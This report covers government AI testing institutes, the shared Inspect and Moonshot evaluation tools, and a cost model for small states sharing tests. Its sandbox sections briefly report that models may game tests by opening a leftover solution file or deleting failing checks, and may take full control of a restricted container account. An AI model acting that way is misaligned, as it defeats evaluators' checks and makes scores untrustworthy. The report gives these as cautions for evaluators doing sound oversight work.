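# Shared open-source tools and joint tests for government evaluation of AI models

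## Who tests AI models for governments, and what they share

Several governments now test advanced AI models, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to learn what they can do and where they fail. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, do most of this testing and also study how to test models. Their names differ (the United Kingdom has an AI Security Institute, the United States a Center for AI Standards and Innovation), and most cannot enforce any rules. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). A small state that wants to regulate AI may be able to use much of what these ten members have built.

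### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a stated scoring method. For example, a tester might ask a model how many days a 100 ml bottle of medicine will last if the patient takes 5 ml twice a day. A short program compares the model's answer with the correct one, 10 days, which the tester wrote down beforehand, and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each such problem is called a task. A task suite is a set of tasks, with their scoring rules, that testers can run on many models. A model that gets 80 tasks right in a suite of 100 scores 80%.

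Some answers can't be scored by comparison alone. If the task is to explain the dose to a worried parent, many different replies would be good, so testers often use a judge model, a second language model that applies written scoring criteria in place of a person. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated evaluation, advises testers to compare a sample of the judge's scores with human scores. It also recommends running each question several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Evaluation frameworks are software that automates the routine work of sending problems to the model, recording what it does and scoring the result. Network members have used two in their joint tests, Inspect from the UK and Moonshot from Singapore. Testers pay for model use by the token, a unit of text of about three-quarters of an English word, so every extra question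 and every repeat adds to the cost.

The test changes when the model acts as an agent. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes agents as systems that plan their own steps and use tools to complete a task. Suppose a tester asks an agent to find last month's complaints on an office computer and email a summary to the manager without naming any customer. The agent lists the folders, opens the wrong file, tries another, writes the summary and sends it. The tester then scores whether the summary is right and whether the agent revealed a customer's name at any step. An early mistake affects every later step, so two runs of the same task can take quite different routes.

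Testers also have to build a sandbox for the agent, a closed computing environment where a model can run code without reaching outside systems. In this case, they would fill it with imitation files and an imitation mail server. A flaw in the sandbox can make the score misleading. The Network warns that a model may score well by opening a solution file left in the sandbox, or by deleting the checks that its work was failing. Testers have to examine the record of the run to catch this. All this makes agent tests more expensive than question-and-answer tests and harder to repeat exactly.

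Most people use AI models through applications that companies have built on them, such as a bank's help desk or a hospital's booking assistant. The Singapore AI Safety Institute observed in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that a large share of evaluation research has focused on models themselves. This gap matters for a small state because another government may well test the underlying model but has little reason to test a booking assistant that works in a language its own people don't speak.

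### How the Network began and what it does now

The UK and US governments announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the time of the AI Safety Summit in Britain. TIME reported that the two governments wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the safety of the most advanced models themselves. At a second summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which became the Network's founding document. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Germany and Italy signed the statement and were potential members, but were left out when the US government named Kenya as the last member for the time being in September 2024.

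The members have stayed the same since. Four are in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea), three in Europe (France, the UK and the European Union), two in North America (Canada and the United States) and one in Africa (Kenya). Singapore has the smallest population, about six million.

They launched the group in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. In its fact sheet for the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce expected members to "harmonize approaches and minimize duplication of resources". It also announced findings from the first of the Network's joint testing exercises, which several members plan, run or score together.

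In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego and changed the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release of 9 December, attributed the change to evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. Politics probably played a part too. The UK had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* noted. The Trump administration had also renamed the US institute, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as a pivot away from "safety". *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that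 houses the institute, lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence as the US body's reasons for taking part. The work on testing methods continued under the new name.

At the same meeting the UK became Network Coordinator, a role that mostly involves convening and drafting. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute committed to leading the writing of more detailed guidance during 2026, starting from points on which members already agreed. They agreed, for example, that testers should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test. They had not agreed on what testers with little money should do first, or on how much a tester should disclose.

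The Network published its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. Individual members also published essays on some of the open questions, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises these essays. France's institute wrote about testing with limited resources. It advised testers to establish first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then to start with light tests and go deeper only where those give a signal. A regulator with only a few staff could adopt this advice immediately.

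*Best Practice* covers only automated tests that already exist. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It leaves out how to build a new test, how to test agents and how to interpret results. Regulators most need guidance on interpreting results, because someone has to decide whether a score of 80% breaks a rule. The members have said they will work on agents next.

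Two later agreements may lead to closer cooperation. On 13 October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership under which they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). On 9 November nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, which the Dutch government reproduces in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also recognised the Network's role in making methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions.

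The repository would be the most useful part for a small state outside the Network, if it is built. The text sets no date for it and names nobody to run or fund it. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the UK signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, but the United States, Google and Meta did not.

### Tools, labour and results

In their founding mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to share technical tools, conduct joint testing exercises and share results from their domestic evaluations, each "as appropriate". These three kinds of sharing save different kinds of work and require different amounts of trust.

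Sharing tools means passing on software and tasks. In the medicine example, one country would give another the hundred questions, the correct answers and the scoring program. The second country still runs the test itself, on its own computers or through its own paid account, so it does not have to believe anyone else's finding. It does depend on the software being free of errors, which its staff can check by reading the code if the software is open source.

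Tools are easy to copy, but tasks can lose their value once they circulate. A developer may train a later model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then score higher on them than it would on new questions. The Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk, but that makes them harder to share widely.

Countries can share labour by dividing one test. Ten countries might each translate its medicine questions into a language their own staff speak, run that part and pool the scores. Few institutes employ speakers of ten languages, so none of them could easily do the whole job alone. Each depends on the others to finish on time and use the same settings. If one team lets the model reason at length before it answers and another does not, their scores are not comparable.

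Sharing results is the most extensive form of cooperation. One country uses another's finding in its own decision instead of repeating the test, which is called reliance here. Reliance saves nearly the whole cost of a test, but it also requires the most information. The receiving authority has to know which version of the model the testers used, with what settings, and whether the test answers the question it has to decide under its own law.

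Testers will not always share that information. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for sharing enough detail that others can understand, trust and responsibly use a result. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, it makes an exception for sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical, biological or cyber threats. These subjects are among the hardest for a small state to test for itself, so it may receive conclusions about them that it cannot check.

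None of the three kinds of sharing gives a country access to the model it wants to test. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them on their own machines, but for other models a tester needs the developer's cooperation, especially before release.

### Testing bodies and regulators

An AI safety institute usually has none of a regulator's powers to demand a company's documents, inspect its models, order changes to its products or fine it. The founding members called their institutes and offices "technical organisations", there to help governments understand risks and to suggest solutions. The European Union is the clearest exception because its member office belongs to the European Commission, which can fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

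The UK's institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's syndicated report *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described reports that the institute would not receive new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold them from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

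In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation again. He was cautious about how long that would last, saying, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Diplomacy restored the access, but a small state with less to offer Washington could not count on the same outcome, and shared software would not help it get access.

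A legal power to demand access would strengthen a regulator's position, at least towards companies that want to sell in its market. But the regulator has to be set up first, and this has gone slowly in the EU. Member states had until August 2025 to name the national authorities that supervise the AI Act. In November 2026 the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Ευρώπη* (2026), reported that 16 of the 27 had still not finished. Six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had named nobody, and ten had made only a provisional choice. These countries already had a common law to apply, but each still had to appoint its own authority, and the Network's tools and test results do not speed up that work.

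### When repeating a test is worth the money

Ten bodies that test the same few models can easily duplicate each other's work. If each of them writes the hundred medicine questions and runs them on five models, together they prepare the test ten times and make fifty runs, when one preparation and five runs would have given a first answer. Skilled testers are scarce, so this duplication also leaves other tests undone. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged the network's members to concentrate on work where they can achieve more together than they could separately.

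Some repetition is worthwhile, however, because independently rerunning a test, known as replication, helps check the first result. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the Network's first joint exercise showed that small differences in method can affect the outcome. The Network also points out that companies hosting the same model may serve versions that differ noticeably in ability. A tester can therefore measure a weakened version without knowing it, and a second team that uses another host may catch this.

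How much the second team learns depends on what it changes in the test. Suppose the hundred medicine questions are a random sample of all possible dosage questions. A score of 80% then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so the true success rate could plausibly be between about 72% and 88%. If ten institutes rerun the same hundred questions on a model that answers consistently, that margin does not shrink, because the institutes have asked nothing new. If each institute writes a hundred new questions and they pool all thousand, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points.

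The same reasoning applies to software. An institute that reruns a test with a partner's scoring program will reproduce any error in that program, but it might find the error if it wrote its own. Sharing tools therefore reduces the work of replicating a test but also makes the replication less independent.

A large institute can pay for both some duplicated work and the checking. A small state has to choose between them, and it must also pay for its own regulator. Does sharing cut a small state's costs enough for it to enforce rules?

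## Working out which costs sharing can remove

Whether sharing saves enough depends on how much a year of testing costs and which parts of that cost other countries can take over. Some costs shrink to almost nothing when ten countries split them, while others stay the same however closely the countries cooperate. A short formula helps to tell the two kinds apart.

### A year of testing alone

Suppose a regulator plans to test six models in a year without help from abroad. Its staff first write the software and the tasks, such as the medicine questions with their answers and scoring program, and then keep them working as models change. This work costs T. The regulator also spends I on secure infrastructure, which consists of computers, a sandbox for agents and accounts with the companies that host models. T and I stay roughly the same whether it tests one model or ten.

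The remaining costs grow with the number of models, M. For each model, staff spend R on running the tests and analysing the results. They spend a further L on local work: testing in the national language, comparing the result with national law, and preparing an evidence file that would survive an appeal. The year's total is

C = T + I + M(R + L)

The sums below are in staff-months (one person's work for a month), with computer and token bills converted into the same unit. All the numbers are invented. With T = 60, I = 24, M = 6, R = 4 and L = 2, testing alone costs 60 + 24 + 6 × (4 + 2) = 120 staff-months, or ten people working full-time for a year. Half of that goes on building and maintaining software and tasks.

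The formula covers an institute that is already running, not the cost of founding one. Planning papers that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law show that the department first had to form a project board, confirm a budget, buy and install computer systems, and bring in technical staff. Foreign software replaces none of these steps. The inspectors and lawyers who act on test results are a further cost.

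### Sharing tools, then results

If N countries split the cost of software and tasks equally, each pays T/N. Each also pays A, the cost of adoption, because its staff have to learn the software, connect it to their own computers and check that the tasks work there. The total becomes

C = T/N + A + I + M(R + L)

With ten countries and A = 9 (three people for three months), this comes to 6 + 9 + 24 + 36 = 75 staff-months. The country saves 45 staff-months, all on building and upkeep. Most of A falls in the first year. If A dropped to 3 in the second year, that year's total would be 69.

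Countries can also divide up the running of tests. Suppose k members test each model and the other members use their results. Each country's share of the running cost is then kR/N per model. In return it spends V per model on checking what its partners did. The total is now

C = T/N + A + I + M(kR/N + V + L)

With k = 2 and V = 0.5, it falls to 58.8 staff-months. The table's last column shows the same arrangement for a country that also gives up its own infrastructure.

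| Staff-months in a year (invented numbers) | Alone | Shared tools | Shared tools and results | The same, without own infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and maintaining software and tasks | 60 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Adopting the shared tools | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Secure infrastructure | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Running and analysing tests | 24 | 24 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Checking partners' results | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
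| Local work | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 75 | 58.8 | 34.8 |

Having a second member test each model adds little work. If only one member tested each model, each country's total would fall from 58.8 to 56.4 staff-months, so an independent check on all six models adds 2.4 staff-months per country. If all ten members tested every model and also checked each other's results, each would need 78 staff-months, slightly more than with shared tools alone.

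Local work takes 12 staff-months in every column. That is a tenth of the total for a country that tests alone and about a third in the arrangement with the lowest total. A country whose language few models handle well, or whose law raises unusual questions, would need more. If L were 5 instead of 2, the lowest total would rise from 34.8 to 52.8 staff-months.

### What the cheapest arrangement gives up

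Without its own infrastructure, the country needs 34.8 staff-months, less than a year's work for three people. It still has to contribute 4.8 staff-months for its share of the runs but has nowhere to do them, so it has to pay a partner or send staff to work on a partner's computers.

This is the lowest total in the table, but the country loses the ability to run tests itself. Suppose a partner finds that a company's chatbot gives wrong medicine doses. The company objects, and a court wants the regulator to repeat the test on the current version. The regulator has to ask the partner, which may be busy or may have lost access to the model. The regulator also can't test a hospital booking assistant that no foreign institute has a reason to examine. Its routine checks become weaker too, because staff can read a partner's report but can't rerun a sample of the questions.

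The 24 staff-months therefore work like an insurance premium. A country that finds this too much could keep a small set-up for question-and-answer tests and leave agent tests to its partners. If the small set-up took 8 staff-months, the total would be 42.8.

Governments may also be able to share part of the infrastructure cost. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says that serious testing requires somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to model providers, and computers to host models, and that most teams develop all this from scratch. The playbook describes how the institute does these things and links to its code where that is public. Other countries can copy the design, but they still have to buy the machines and employ people to run them. If the design saved a third of I, the total with shared tools would fall from 75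 to 67.

### When sharing stops paying

The ranking of the arrangements depends on the numbers used. The next table changes one value at a time and keeps the country's own infrastructure in every case.

| Changed value | Alone | Shared tools | Shared tools and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 75 | 58.8 |
| Software and tasks cost 8 instead of 60 | 68 | 69.8 | 53.6 |
| Two countries instead of ten | 120 | 99 | 102 |
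| One model instead of six | 90 | 45 | 42.3 |
| Thirty models instead of six | 264 | 219 | 138 |

Sharing tools saves a country staff time only if it saves more on T than adoption takes, that is, if T(1 − 1/N) > A. With ten countries and A = 9, T has to exceed 10 staff-months. For a regulator that needs only a short set of questions in its own language, T may well be lower than that, and writing its own scoring program could take less time than learning someone else's. For a regulator that wants to test agents, T is almost certainly higher than 10 staff-months.

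Sharing results saves staff time if R(1 − k/N) > V. With only two countries and two tests per model, each country still tests everything itself and has to do the checking as well, so sharing makes it worse off. With three countries, sharing saves time. The outcome depends a good deal on V, whose value is invented. With ten countries, the saving disappears once checking takes more than 3.2 staff-months per model, which could happen if a partner withholds the questions or the record of the run.

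In this example, the number of models never changes the order, but it changes which kind of sharing saves more. Shared tools save 45 staff-months however many models the country tests. Shared results save another 2.7 per model, so they overtake shared tools only at 17 models a year. Few institutes work at that pace. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the British institute had tested more than 30 models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year. A small state that tests two or three models a year would get most of its saving from free software and tasks, the kind of sharing that requires the least trust.

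### What governments spend now

The UK spends by far the most. In mid-2026 its AI Security Institute reported funding of £66m per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5bn. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put total government backing at £360m in May, while the American institute was to receive about US$10m that year.

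Australia's budget is much smaller. Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists A$29.8m over four years from 2025-26, about A$7.5m a year, and A$7.9m a year from 2029-30. The responsible minister told AAP that the institute was still recruiting and would give advice rather than regulate.

Canada's institute began in 2024 with C$50m over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). That averages C$10m a year, but much of it pays for outside research. The Logic reported that C$27m would go to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, which leaves about C$4.6m a year for everything else. In June 2026 the department promised another C$50m to expand the institute, partly for evaluating models. A further C$2m for research on cyber defence followed in December, according to HeadTopics' *Solomon announces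 $2M for AI cybersecurity defence*.

The only public budget figure for Singapore's institute seems to come from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, which puts it at around A$11m a year. Kenya appears to have published neither a budget nor a staff number for its member body, and official staff numbers also seem to be missing for Australia, Canada and Singapore.

The EU has published staff numbers for its AI Office but apparently no separate budget for testing. In 2026, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press counts of that unit differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 in July, and a New York Times report summarised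 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) gave about 40 in the autumn.

The AI Office also shows how many people enforcement takes. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. The think tank Pour Demain considers this too few. It recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

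None of these figures separates testing from other work. The British institute also funds research, with more than £15m in grants. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists testing as one of three goals, along with supporting regulators and shaping policy. So the published budgets can't provide actual values for T, I or R, but they give a sense of scale.

The EU's safety unit has about 40 people, who provide about 480 staff-months a year. Testing on its own would take the unit 120 staff-months, a quarter of the total, and shared tools would cut that to less than a sixth of the total. If each post in Australia costs A$250,000 a year with overheads (another invented number), Australia's budget pays for about 30 people. Testing on its own would occupy a third of them, and testing with shared tools about a fifth. A country with half Australia's budget would need two-thirds of its staff to test on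 its own and about two-fifths to test with shared tools.

On these assumptions, an institute of 15 people might be able to test models only if it has free tools. The UK's institute has over 100 technical staff, so ten people are less than a tenth of the total.

### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have measured how much money or staff time governments save by sharing AI testing tools. The nearest thing to a figure comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. According to the AI Security Institute, Apollo tried Inspect for three months, then dropped its own framework, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". It now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect.

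This is a good reason to think that T is large, since Apollo already had working software and still preferred to switch. But it is a single case, reported by the institute that makes Inspect, and the account omits how many people would have worked for those months. The length of the trial suggests that adoption also takes work, even for specialists. The institute also reports that other government bodies use Inspect and its sandboxing tools, but doesn't name them or estimate what they saved.

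Better numbers would be easy to collect. The UK could publish how many staff-months it spends on Inspect each year, which would give the software part of T. A new institute could record, from its first day, the hours its staff spend on adoption and infrastructure. Until such numbers are available, a small state should treat the 45 staff-months in the example as an illustration and put its own estimates into the formula.

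### Who pays for upkeep

The calculations so far divide T equally among ten countries. In practice, the UK built Inspect and gives it away, with outside programmers contributing some of the code. Suppose the UK supplied all 60 staff-months itself. The other nine countries would then each spend 69 staff-months on adoption, infrastructure and their own tests, saving 51 compared with testing alone, while the UK would still spend 120.

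Economists call free software of this kind a public good, because one more user takes nothing away from the others and nobody can exclude a country that hasn't contributed. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride, or let others do the work. A country that stops contributing its 6 staff-months saves all 6, while the other nine each contribute only about 0.7 more to make up the difference. If every country reasons this way, nobody maintains the software.

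The UK has reasons to keep paying for Inspect. It uses the tool for many of its own evaluations and would need something similar even if no other country used it. Giving away copies adds little to the cost, and outside users find errors and contribute improvements. The UK's institute also has money for now. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120m for it in October, but did not say over how many years.

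However, the Treasury presented the money as part of a package to protect Britain and reduce its dependence on foreign technology. British ministers decide what the institute works on, and users in other countries have no vote. If its budget were cut, the institute would probably keep the features it needs and drop those that matter mainly to others, such as support for smaller languages.

Open-source code would limit the harm if the UK withdrew, because other countries could keep their copies and continue the work. Nine countries could maintain the software and tasks with about 6.7 staff-months of work each and still be far better off than if each tested alone. Getting all nine to agree would be difficult, because each would prefer the other eight to do the work.

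An annual subscription would spread the cost. Governments already budget for membership of international AI bodies. BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026), for example, lists C$6.2m over four years for Canada's continued participation in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. But anyone can download Inspect without paying, so a subscription would be a donation, and a finance ministry looking for savings would soon notice that it was optional. Restricting the code to subscribers would solve that problem but do too much harm, because the poorest countries would lose access and outside programmers would have less reason to contribute. Equal fees would also be unfair, since 6 staff-months would be a much greater burden for an institute of ten people than for the UK.

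Members could contribute staff instead. Six staff-months is one engineer for half a year, and the engineer would return knowing how to repair the software. METR, an American organisation that tests advanced models, already does something similar. It has built its own testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to Inspect.

The main objection is that engineers are scarcer than money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office, which has well over 100 responsibilities, had hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its recruits turned down far more from AI companies. Contributors also tend to add the features they need themselves, so the British team has to do the dull repairs.

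A joint fund could pay for those repairs. Britain's AI Security Institute already leads one, the Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems behave as intended. New partners brought the fund to £27m in February 2026, when it announced grants to 60 projects. Canada's institute signed a C$1m partnership with Britain's in July 2025 to fund research in the same field. So governments can pool money for AI safety work and let one institute run the programme.

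Upkeep is harder to fund with grants, because grants pay for projects with an end date and software needs repairs for as long as people use it. Donors also prefer announcing discoveries to announcing bug fixes. If the British institute ran the fund, the UK would remain in charge. If AI companies paid in, they would be helping to fund the software that governments use to test the companies' models.

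An international body could be a neutral host for the fund, and governments are discussing two such bodies. Finland and Norway lead an initiative to create a body that would monitor AI safety. The initiative has 20 other signatories and the EU's backing. Canada wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. In December 2026, reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether the board would definitely exist, and he gave no direct answer.

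Lending an engineer is probably the best choice for a small institute that can spare one, because the institute gains some skills in return. An institute that can't should at least keep its own copy of the software and train one person to maintain it, in case the British funding runs out.

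## Adopting the shared software and a safe place to run it

An institute can download Inspect in minutes and run its first question the same day. Learning to use it correctly takes longer, and building a place where agents can safely run code takes longer still. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers free code or advice for each of these steps.

### From a question to a score

The British government released Inspect on 10 May 2024. Its press release, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), listed foreign governments among the intended users and claimed that no state-backed body had released such a platform before. JJ Allaire, who had earlier worked on the popular statistics program RStudio, led Inspect's development. In *UK AI Safety Institute’s Inspect Testing Platform* (2024), he explained that the AI Safety Institute chose open source to build trust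 and encourage others to take part.

Testers write tests in the programming language Python. AISI's *Tutorial* explains that each test has three parts. The dataset holds the problems, each with its correct answer or criteria for a good one. The solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer grades it. A few lines of code join these parts into an Inspect task, which can contain hundreds of problems.

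Take the medicine question again. The dataset is a table with one row per problem. In the first row, the input is "How many days will a 100 ml bottle last if the patient takes 5 ml twice a day? Reply with a number only", and the target is 10. The simplest solver sends the input to the model and collects the reply. The scorer looks for a number in the reply and compares it with the target. The tester saves all this in a file called doses.py and types one command:

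`inspect eval doses.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna --epochs 3`

The command names the file and the model, and tells Inspect to ask each question three times. Suppose the model replies 10, 10 and 20, because the third time it overlooks that the patient takes two doses a day. Inspect scores the replies 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.67 on this question. It then averages the scores for all hundred questions and can also report the standard error.

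Besides passing a question to the model, a solver can instruct it to act as a pharmacist, reason step by step or criticise its own draft before answering. In one of AISI's examples, the model has to name the capital of Australia and can request a hint. If it does, the solver gives it the hint that the city isn't Sydney or Melbourne and starts with C. Each addition changes what the score means, because a model that gets 80% after criticising its own drafts may do worse when a parent asks it a question and it answers without that step.

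Scorers probably need the most care. The tester can use a judge model to grade free-text answers, but Inspect uses the model under test as its own judge unless the tester names another. A regulator that missed this setting would publish scores that the model gave itself. Simple comparison can also fail, since a scorer that looks for digits may mark a correct answer of "ten days" as wrong, so someone has to read a sample of the replies.

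Each AI company has its own way of receiving questions and returning answers, and Inspect handles these differences. To switch companies, the tester installs that company's Python package, adds an account key and changes the model's name in the command. AISI's *Inspect* shows these steps for six providers and lists ten more hosting services and programs for running models locally. A country that wrote its own framework would have to build these connections and repair them whenever a company changed its interface.

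Inspect also writes a log of every run, including failed ones. According to AISI's *Log Files*, each log contains the model's name, the settings, every question, reply and score, the number of tokens and any errors. For most large providers, it also includes the company's ID for each request, so a regulator can ask the company about a particular reply.

Staff can correct a score later, for instance if the judge model made a mistake. Inspect then keeps the old score and records who changed it and why. But the log is an ordinary file, and AISI warns that whoever wrote it controls every field. The record of changes helps honest colleagues understand each other's corrections but can't stop someone from rewriting the whole file. An institute that expects companies to challenge its results should store an untouched copy of the log where the testers can't alter it.

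### Rerunning the test in a second country

A second country that wants to repeat the test needs the Inspect task, the dataset and the first country's settings. Inspect can extract the settings from the log and write them to a small file, which the second country uses for its own run. If the questions stay in the original language, the second country only has to add its own account with the company that hosts the model.

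Most other changes don't require programming either. The exceptions listed in AISI's *Tasks* are the dataset, the scorer and the metrics (the formulas that combine individual scores into a total).

| Change | How the second country makes it | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Own account with the provider | Enters its own key | None, if the provider serves both countries the same model |
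| Another model | Changes one name in the command | Compares two models on the same test |
| More repeats, or different limits on time or tokens | Changes an option | Scores may shift, and the log shows the new settings |
| Another judge model | Changes an option, if the author of the test allowed for this | Scores may shift without any change in the model's answers |
| Other prompts or tools for the model | Names another solver | Measures the model in a different set-up |
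| Translated questions | Supplies a new dataset and edits the code | Creates a new test, which needs its own check |
| Another scorer | Writes a few lines of code | Can apply to the old replies as well as new ones |

Translation takes the most work. A small state may have to translate the questions, the solver's prompt and the judge model's instructions, then check that the scorer still works. In many languages people write two and a half as 2,5, which a scorer written for English might read as 25.

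The last row of the table describes an inexpensive check, in which a country applies its own scorer to the replies in a partner's log. This uses no tokens if the scorer is a simple program. It can reveal errors in the partner's scoring, but not in how the partner ran the test. Rescoring a log carries a security risk, as does resuming an interrupted run from one, because Inspect runs code named in the log. AISI advises doing either only with logs that the user trusts. Opening and reading a log does not run such code.

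Some differences between two runs are easy to miss. Inspect reads default settings from a file on the tester's own computer, and these override the settings in the Inspect task. A line left over from an earlier project could change how much the model's answers vary, though comparing the two logs would show the difference in settings. For agent tests, the two countries also need to agree on the exact software in the sandbox, since the publisher of a standard sandbox template can update it without changing its name.

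### Giving an agent somewhere to work

For the agent that has to find last month's complaints and email a summary, the dataset row contains the instruction and lists the imitation files that Inspect should copy into the sandbox. The solver is now a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, sees the result and continues until it submits an answer. In AISI's example, the agent searches a Linux computer for a hidden piece of text, and may submit up to three answers and exchange up to 30 messages. Testers can also limit tokens, time or cost, which matters to a small institute because an agent that keeps repeating steps without progress keeps spending money.

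Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the agent's commands into it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason for this design, since nothing runs in the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. The usual sandbox is a Docker container, a compartment that shares the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, separates the agent from the host more strictly but needs more memory and setup.

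AISI's *Sandboxing* lists eight options. Docker and "local" come with Inspect, and the other six are separate packages. The "local" option runs everything directly on the tester's computer, so it provides no protection.

The default Docker set-up has no internet connection, but testers can lose this protection without noticing. If they supply their own configuration, it completely replaces the default, and Docker normally allows outgoing connections, so they have to add their own line to block internet access. Even then, the block covers only programs inside the container. Web search tools and custom scorers run outside it and can still go online.

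AISI also tells users not to rely on giving the agent a restricted account in the container, because a capable model may gain full control of it. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to work, but not whether it is missing security updates. Someone at the institute has to install those on every machine, so even though the sandbox is free, the institute still needs a person who understands networks and keeps up with security news.

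### Using Moonshot as well

Singapore's framework, Moonshot, has some of the same features. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit body under Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, maintains it as open-source software. A Moonshot "recipe" combines a dataset with a metric that scores the answers, and a "cookbook" is a collection of recipes. Moonshot also helps with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Staff can start tests and read the results on a web page, which makes Moonshot easier to use for people who don't program.

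Network members have used both frameworks in joint tests, so a newcomer may receive tests in either format. Moving the hundred medicine questions from one to the other would be easy, because both store questions with their correct answers. Reproducing the score is harder, because the new version has to give the model each question in the same words, accept the same answers and average the results in the same way. The only safe check is to run both versions on one model and examine every answer that they score differently. Anyone who later corrects a question has to correct it in both versions.

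Agent tests would need far more work. An Inspect agent test consists largely of its solver, tools and sandbox, which have no obvious place in a recipe made of questions and a metric, so an engineer would have to rebuild them.

Converting an important test to a second framework now and then provides an independent check on the scoring program, but this benefit doesn't justify maintaining every test in both. An institute that wants to test agents should use Inspect for its daily work. One that mainly checks chatbots and has more policy staff than programmers might do better with Moonshot.

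### Who uses Inspect

The best evidence of adoption comes from METR, the American testing organisation. Mischa Spiegelmock, of its technical staff, called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. AISI published the quotation, but METR's platform is open source, so anyone can check that it uses Inspect. Apollo Research's switch to Inspect, which AISI also reported, is good evidence too. Apollo particularly wanted the secure sandboxes for agents and the tools for studying what happens inside a model.

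Evidence of adoption by governments is weaker. In August 2025 AISI reported that it had helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt its sandbox software. The center is the only other government user AISI has named in its announcements of these tools.

The joint tests show that several other institutes have at least some experience with Inspect, but probably don't show that they use it every day. The European Commission's Interoperable Europe portal has published a description of Inspect, so at least some EU officials know about it. Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on best practice in evaluation, which makes it a likely user of Inspect but doesn't prove that it uses it.

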